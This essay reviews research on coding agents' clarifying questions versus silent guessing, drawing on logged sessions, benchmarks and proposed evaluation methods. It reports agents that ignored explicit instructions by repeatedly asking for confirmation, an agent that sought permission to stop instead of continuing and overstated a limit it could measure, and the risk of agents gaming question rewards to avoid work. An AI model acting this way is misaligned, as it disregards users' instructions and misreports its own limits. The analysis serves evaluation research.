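People who work with a coding agent interactively can usually answer its questions, so records of their sessions show what agents do when asking is possible. King and Flanigan justify their benchmark partly by citing such records, in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time and agents sought clarification only 1% to 2% of the time. These two figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that agents ask far too little. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, the agent stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it.

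### Questions in logged coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) calculates both figures from the sessions of developers who had installed Entire, an open-source logging tool, and published the logs with their code on GitHub. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions from about 200 projects. By September the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts, from 707 projects.

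A turn runs from a user's prompt to the agent's response, and it counts as a clarification if the agent uses the AskUserQuestion tool. Questions in ordinary messages apparently don't count. Claude Code asked in 1.4% of turns in the April data and about 3% in the September data. Baumann and colleagues describe the rate as relatively stable from January to September, so the difference between the data releases probably comes from the added projects or from how clarifications were counted.

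The 44% combines interruptions (5% of turns) with messages that push back after the agent has finished (39%). In the September data, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Pushback includes reports that the code doesn't work and changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which no earlier question would have prevented. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The 44% is therefore not the share of turns in which the agent should have asked.

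A per-turn rate also looks low next to benchmark ask rates because benchmarks count whole runs. Sessions in the September data average nearly 13 prompts. If each turn had an independent 3% chance of a question, about a third of such sessions would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since questions tend to cluster in the same sessions. Agents also have little reason to ask in many turns, because the user only wants existing code explained or a routine commit made. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.

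The sample consists of early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The tool publishes a log only when the developer commits some work, so sessions in which the developer threw everything away may be missing, including some of the agents' worst guesses.

### Why Anthropic's figures are higher

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. In the April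 SWE-chat data, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked questions.

Differences between products can't explain the gap in question rates, because Baumann and colleagues used only Claude Code sessions for the comparison. The two sources roughly agree about interruptions. Anthropic reports them in 5% of turns for new users and about 9% for experienced ones, and the SWE-chat rate was between 3.3% and 6.0%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Only the question rates differ widely, which suggests that the main difference is in what each study counts as a question.

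Anthropic's category seems to be much wider. Claude classified the reasons for its own stops, and the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Others were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), request missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that share also held for the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to clarify the request in about 2% of those turns, close to the SWE-chat rate. The match is partly coincidental, because agents can also use AskUserQuestion to offer choices.

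Task difficulty probably contributes. The 16.4% applies only to the hardest tasks, and by Anthropic's comparison the rate on the simplest ones must be below 8.2%. Most turns in both datasets are short, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and under a minute in SWE-chat, so the rate for all turns would be closer to the lower figure.

The agent's instructions may also have changed between the two periods. In July 2026, after Anthropic's study had ended, Milco found the paragraph telling Claude Code that its user could not answer. The stable rate in SWE-chat is some evidence against a sudden drop in questions for all users, but a change that affected only some of them might not show up in that rate.

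Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the rate. The company says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so at least one developer is trying to reduce silent guessing.

### Wrong guesses that users noticed

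Neither study connects the questions agents didn't ask to the mistakes those questions might have prevented. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for breakdowns that the developer visibly objected to. After a second check for evidence, 16,118 remained.

In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those, the request had left out something important. In one, the developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built infinite scrolling. That makes about 1,900 wrong guesses about incomplete requests, or roughly nine per 100 sessions. The estimate is rough because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

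Some developers in the same sessions had the opposite complaint. Their agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, even when the developers repeated the request. Tang and colleagues count this as breaking an explicit constraint, the most common kind of failure in their data.

Such records can't show how many questions an agent should have asked. When an agent carries on without asking, the request may have been complete, or the agent may have found the missing detail in the code or guessed it correctly. If it guessed wrong, the developer may have fixed the code by hand or never noticed. The records count a wrong guess only if the developer objects in the chat. Even then, a question might not have helped, because some people don't know what they want until they see a first attempt. To find out which questions were needed, researchers would have to make agents ask at randomly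 chosen points in real sessions and compare the results with those from similar sessions where the agents didn't ask.

### What real requests leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared real requests from SWE-chat with benchmark tasks. They took the first request from each session and removed those that weren't software tasks, which left 718. They then used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of these requests, and of 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, into categories such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a fault.

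In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark issues were that sparse. The difference in length was smaller. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, against 1,672 to 2,776 in the benchmarks. Some users probably raised the average by pasting in long error messages or code, since a request like "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." has fewer than 50 characters.

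To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues cut 381 benchmark issues down to the categories of information that real users typically include and rewrote them in a casual style. Seven models attempted both versions in mini-SWE-agent, with no user to answer questions. All seven scored lower on the shorter version, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The loss was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. The shorter version also changed the ranking, moving MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth place to second.

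Kim and colleagues then removed one category at a time for four of the models. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, details of the user's system and extras lowered the resolve rate by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered the rate most, by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one model. The casual style made no consistent difference.

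These results support Vijayvargiya and colleagues' distinction between details an agent can find in the code and details about what the user wants. Six of the seven models spent more per task on the shorter requests, by 6.2% on average, but solved fewer of them. Asking about the desired behaviour would supply the missing information that hurt performance most, and Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools ask for it before the agent starts work.

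The 6.4-point drop is much smaller than the drops in Ambig-SWE, where GPT-4o had removed most of each issue, and it's probably a better guide to how much ordinary vagueness hurts performance. It doesn't measure a user's final result, though, because a real user can correct the agent in the next message. Reasonable guesses may also fail the hidden tests, as the audits of both source benchmarks found. Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may infer more of the missing details.

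### Permission to act is a different matter

Many users have stopped approving their agent's individual actions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In that mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment.

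Auto mode reduces supervision but doesn't settle whether the agent should ask about the task. The agent can still ask a question if the user is reading along. The classifier checks for danger, so it is unlikely to block a harmless edit to the wrong method, as in the Astropy issue, which the user can easily undo. But auto mode makes it easier to leave the agent alone. Nuro, a company that Anthropic cites, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning.

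According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan describes what the agent is about to build, so approving it partly clarifies the task. The high rejection rate fits the SWE-chat data, in which leaving plan mode accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. People who choose to plan first may be unusually particular, but these figures suggest that users pay attention when the agent shows them how it has understood the task.

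People also tend to approve permission prompts more readily after answering many of them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt displayed a dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on an artificial project, so they may have been less careful than usual. Clarifying questions are harder to answer without thinking than yes-or-no prompts, but an agent that asked dozens of them would probably also get worse answers as the session went on.

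### The case for fewer questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure how much effort questions take to answer. Each question counts as one unit of effort, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. A question is avoidable if the agent already has the answer or could look it up, if the task doesn't need the question, or if the user can't answer it. A language model scores both additions. When human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, their view of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

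Eight models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their original task score, so many of the dropped questions had contributed little. The results may not apply to programming, where an agent can often search the code before asking, but a wrong guess can also do more damage. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking, so a higher ask rate is not in itself an improvement.

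Some of an agent's questions in a real programming project were also of doubtful use. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines Claude Code sessions from one effort to make low-level code run faster. The agent asked the human 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. The large gains in speed followed questions from the human that made the agent look at a different part of the system or doubt a limit it had claimed. The agent did this with measurements it could have made all along, and none of the large gains followed a message that supplied information it lacked. An agent may use its questions to seek permission to finish when it should keep looking, though one project can't show how common this is.

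A question can even make the result worse. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement that the user had left out, 53% were about one that the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent completed the original version of the task without asking anything.

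## Proposed remedies in scaffolds, training and score reporting

Lifting a ban on questions lets an agent ask, but the agent still has to notice what is missing and choose a question worth the user's time. Researchers have tried to help by adding a second agent that looks for gaps and by training a model to write better questions. Neither remedy helps explain why an agent guessed in someone else's benchmark, which requires evaluators to change how they run their tests and what they publish.

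### A second agent that looks for gaps

*Ask or Assume*, which Edwards and Schuster released in March 2026, splits the work between two agents. The main agent explores the project and edits the code. An intent agent follows the record of that work, reviews the main agent's proposed next step, and decides whether to ask the user something first.

Edwards and Schuster tested this scaffold, built on OpenHands, on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents resolved 69.40% of the issues, while a single agent doing both jobs resolved 61.20%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the paper's June revision, reports that an agent that could not ask resolved 54.80%, and one with the complete issues resolved 70.40% (70.80% in the paper's first version). Asking therefore closed about 41% of the gap between those two results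 for the single agent and 94% for the pair.

The intent agent also judged well when to ask. It asked about 68.8% of the issues, averaging 3.06 questions on each. On the rest, the pair resolved 76.92% and the agent that could not ask resolved 77.56%, a difference of one issue out of 156. Judging from the published figures, the resolve rate rose from about 44% to 66% on the issues it did ask about.

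Some of the pair's advantage over the single agent may come from asking questions earlier. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the run, when much of the work was already done.

The intent agent did less well in a test by other researchers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four models on requests for Python programs. Each underspecified request came with a list of the questions it called for. On average, 33% of the intent agent's questions matched a new item on the list, and it covered 24% of the listed questions. With a plain prompt that let the model ask or write code, the figures were 42% and 19%. So the intent agent found a few more gaps but asked a larger share of needless questions. Fang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and these tasks probably gave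 it much less recorded work to examine than a GitHub issue does.

Their own method, CONTRA, checks whether a question matters before asking it. A model writes two plausible answers to the question and three programs for each answer, then runs all six on the same inputs. If the two groups never produce clearly different outputs, CONTRA drops the question. This raised the two figures to 45% and 38%, but CONTRA still missed most of the listed questions and needs six programs for every question it checks.

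### Training a model to ask fewer, better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small separate model with 8 billion parameters, to write questions for a coding agent. It sends all its questions to a simulated user before the agent starts work.

CLARITI first learned from 3,000 examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours the ones with the highest reward. The obvious reward would be whether the coding agent went on to solve the issue, but that would take a full run for every set of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a larger model score the questions themselves instead:

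reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that are neither near-copies of each other nor templates that would fit any issue. If either share is below half, the whole set of questions scores zero. Without the non-redundancy check, CLARITI could earn credit by asking questions about facts it already had, since those are easy to answer.

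Answerability is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full issue, which stands in for what the user knows. A question's relevance depends on the kind of information it requests. In an analysis of 700 runs, error information had a weight of 0.340, implementation details 0.184 and expected behaviour 0.105. The other categories all had lower weights than error information.

The table shows results for 250 shortened issues, with the same coding agent throughout.

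| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two are about equally good, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. It closed three quarters of the gap between the shortened and complete issues.

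Extra questions stop helping partly because agents run out of good ones. In the same study, the share of answerable questions fell as agents asked more, and success levelled off. By the paper's measure, about 37% of CLARITI's questions and 37% of GPT-5's were answerable. That is roughly one useful answer per issue for CLARITI and two for GPT-5, so the second answer seems to have added little. The coding agent also has to read every reply, and the useless ones may distract it.

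The same pattern appears in other tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that success on airline and retail tasks rose from about 15% when agents asked no questions to just over 21% with a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. In *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), where agents turn descriptions into computer-aided designs, a compulsory second round of questions raised the completeness of the clarification from 80% to 81%.

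It is less clear which parts of CLARITI's reward matter. Without the answerability reward, success fell to 24.4%, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. But answerability fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano had a 29.6% success rate with answerability also at 34%, so something else about the questions must have become worse too.

The weights may not suit real users either. CLARITI learned to ask about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. But real requests nearly always state the problem, and Kim and colleagues found that for bug fixes, omitting the desired behaviour hurt most. Desired behaviour has less than a third of the weight of error information. The confidence intervals behind the weights overlap, so a version of CLARITI trained on real requests might reasonably rank the categories differently.

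### A four-cell check

To find out why an agent guessed, an evaluator can run the same underspecified tasks under four conditions, which cover every combination of whether the prompt forbids questions and whether a simulated user answers them. The model, tools, step limit and tests stay the same.

The instruction should be a single sentence, such as "Do not ask the user questions." It should not add that the user is absent, because that would be false in one of the conditions and would mix the effect of the ban with the effect of the user's absence. A separate sentence in all four conditions should state truthfully whether anyone is available. When nobody is, the scaffold should answer any question by saying that the user is unavailable, and let the agent continue. OpenHands' example of a canned reply would spoil the comparison because it contains its own ban.

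A fifth run gives the agent the complete tasks, with a user present and questions allowed. This run sets a ceiling for the score, and most questions the agent asks will be unnecessary.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent asks when it has permission and a user, and stops asking under the ban | The instruction causes the silent guesses |
| The agent asks when a user is available, and guesses when the prompt says nobody is | The agent is adapting to the evaluation setup |
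| The agent guesses silently even with permission and a user | The model has a habit of continuing, or doesn't notice the gap |
| The agent asks as often with the ban as without it | The model ignores the instruction |
| The agent asks and gets replies, but its score doesn't rise | The questions are poor, the agent doesn't use the answers, or the user lacks the missing detail |
| The agent also fails the complete tasks | The model can't do the work, or the tests are faulty |

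Several explanations can apply at once, so the size of each difference matters. By the earlier arithmetic, the ban would lower Model B's score by 16 points when someone could answer questions and would not change it otherwise. If a ban raises an agent's score when nobody can answer, the scaffold may be faulty, ending runs at the first question instead of sending a reply.

If an agent asks nothing even though it is allowed to and a user is there to answer, it needs another run with a prompt that warns that details are missing. If it then asks good questions, it is able to ask, but earlier it either missed the gaps or didn't treat them as a reason to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that noticing is often the problem. It tested 11 models with an instruction to ask about ambiguous requests instead of guessing, and they still acted without asking first in 38.8% of the ambiguous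 runs. The rate was 10.6% when the possible targets were largely isolated items and 76.1% when they belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring meeting, though the 76.1% comes from only eight tasks. The instruction was the same throughout, so a general unwillingness to ask can't explain the difference.

No published study appears to have run all four conditions. Liu and Han varied only the ban, but their scripted user supplied the missing item whether or not GPT-5.4 asked, so the experiment can't show how much worse the model does when a ban keeps it from getting answers. Pu and colleagues varied a note about how busy a responsive user was, but even the strictest version didn't forbid questions. No one seems to have compared coding agents with and without an outright ban when a simulated user was available to answer.

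A related experiment on requests for permission, reported in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), shows that testing a single sentence is practical. The experiment replaced "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt with a sentence that limited approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request required it. Across 1,920 runs with each prompt, two models made 112 needless requests with the new sentence, compared with 278 with the old one. In a larger repeat on new tasks, the models asked for necessary approval about as often with the new sentence as with the old (2,199 of 3,840 runs, against 2,205), and successful runs rose from 2,771 to 2,866. A better-worded rule can evidently reduce needless questions with little effect on useful ones, at least for these two models.

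### What to publish with a score

Few evaluators will run five conditions for every model, but all of them can publish the prompt. They should include all the text the model received, including tool descriptions and canned replies, because a template may omit text that the software inserts only in some configurations. Readers also need the scaffold's version, its settings and its rule for ending a run, since those details determined whether the question tool worked in Codex.

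Evaluators should report how often an agent asks questions as well as how often it succeeds. In *Ask or Assume*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 both resolved 69.40% of the issues with the two-agent scaffold. Claude asked questions on 68.8% of them and averaged 3.06 questions on each, while Kimi asked on 87% and averaged 8.71. The resolve rate doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a company whose programmers have to answer the questions.

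Reports of an ask rate should define what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* counts explicit requests to the user or controller for relevant information or permission, and excludes an agent's checks on its own work. Reports should also include a figure from complete tasks, since an agent that always asks would score 100% on the incomplete ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks, reports both how often an agent asks about vague instructions and how often it makes the right decision across vague and complete ones. Methods with similar ask rates differed substantially in how often they made the right decision.

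Evaluations can estimate the value of questions more reliably by switching the user's answers on and off than by comparing runs in which the agent asked with runs in which it didn't. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on tasks that they also failed when the request was complete, so questions would look harmful in the second comparison even if they helped. Among runs of the same task, success was higher with a question for four models and lower for five.

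*SWE-Clar* (2026) scores clarification separately from programming. Its agents question a simulated client about new software and must finish asking before they start building. They then take a test on the client's requirements and, in a separate branch, write the software. The two scores distinguish an agent that understood the client but wrote bad code from one that wrote good code for the wrong requirements.

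Crediting abstention takes little extra work. If evaluators publish counts of correct results, wrong results, unanswered questions and abstentions, readers can apply the penalty for wrong results that suits their use. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* already sorts runs without any action into clarification, refusal, deferment and empty output. Abstaining from a fully specified task should still count as a failure, or an agent could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) proposes a full test of abstention to pair with the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, but its trial covers only ten tasks, with 50 runs per model.

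### Stated assumptions when nobody can answer

When an agent runs unattended and can't ask a question, the best alternative is often to make a reasonable guess and leave a note about it. An agent that repairs `Header.fromstring` can explain why it chose that method and state that the method decodes bytes as Latin-1. Someone who reads the note can correct a wrong guess in a minute, whereas without it they might have to find the mistake in the code.

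Benchmarks could already grade such notes. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, uses a language model to classify each response by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. A benchmark made by removing details from tasks allows a stricter check, because its builders know what they removed. They can count how many of those details the note mentions and how many of the listed assumptions concern a real gap. The second count discourages an agent from listing many assumptions in the hope of covering the right one.

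The grader also has to check that the code follows the note. In the toy returns project, the new priority could apply to returns only or to every queue. The evaluator could write one set of tests for each reading and run the set that matches the agent's stated choice. This would accept both defensible answers and still catch an agent whose code doesn't match its note. The extra tests take work to write, and the approach becomes impractical when a task has dozens of reasonable readings.

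A good note about the agent's assumption should score lower than a correct result, because the user may still have to redo the work. It should get no credit if the agent has done something irreversible, such as deleting the wrong database, because the note can't restore the data. If an agent would have to guess before taking an irreversible action, it should leave the action undone and report what it needs to know.

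### Cost, repeatability and questions that avoid work

The four-cell check is affordable for a large developer but expensive for a small research group. If one task in five comes out differently when a condition changes, the evaluator needs about 625 attempts per condition for the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the resolve rate. At Terminal-Bench's average of just under $4 a trial, five conditions would cost about $11,500, not counting the simulated user. Ask rates tend to change by much more. A 20-point drop would show up in roughly 60 attempts per condition, which is enough to tell whether a ban is stopping an agent from asking questions.

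Tests with human users are hard to repeat. This is partly true of simulated users too, because their behaviour changes with the model that plays them. Scripts remove most of the variation. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, uses fixed rules to decide whether a question asks about the missing detail. The rules gave the same result as a language model in 193 of 200 cases. SWE-Clar uses a more flexible simulated user and has a second model check each reply before the agent sees it. Evaluators who use either method should publish the script or the simulator's prompt, and repeat some runs with a different simulator.

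The most serious objection to rewarding agents for asking questions is that they might ask in order to avoid work. The agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* came close to this by frequently offering to stop. *AM-Bench*'s estimate of the value of questions would also be a bad training target, because an agent could earn credit by asking one pointless question about every task and doing nothing else.

The remedy is to make the agent finish the task after it gets an answer, and to give no credit for the question itself. A small penalty for each question then favours an agent that looks in the code first. The penalty should reflect how much an interruption burdens the user, because if it is too high, the agent will go back to guessing instead of asking. CLARITI's reward shows that training can discourage bad questions without suppressing all questions. On one issue from the plotting library Matplotlib,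 GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, GPT-5 nano asked only for facts already in the issue, and CLARITI asked nothing.
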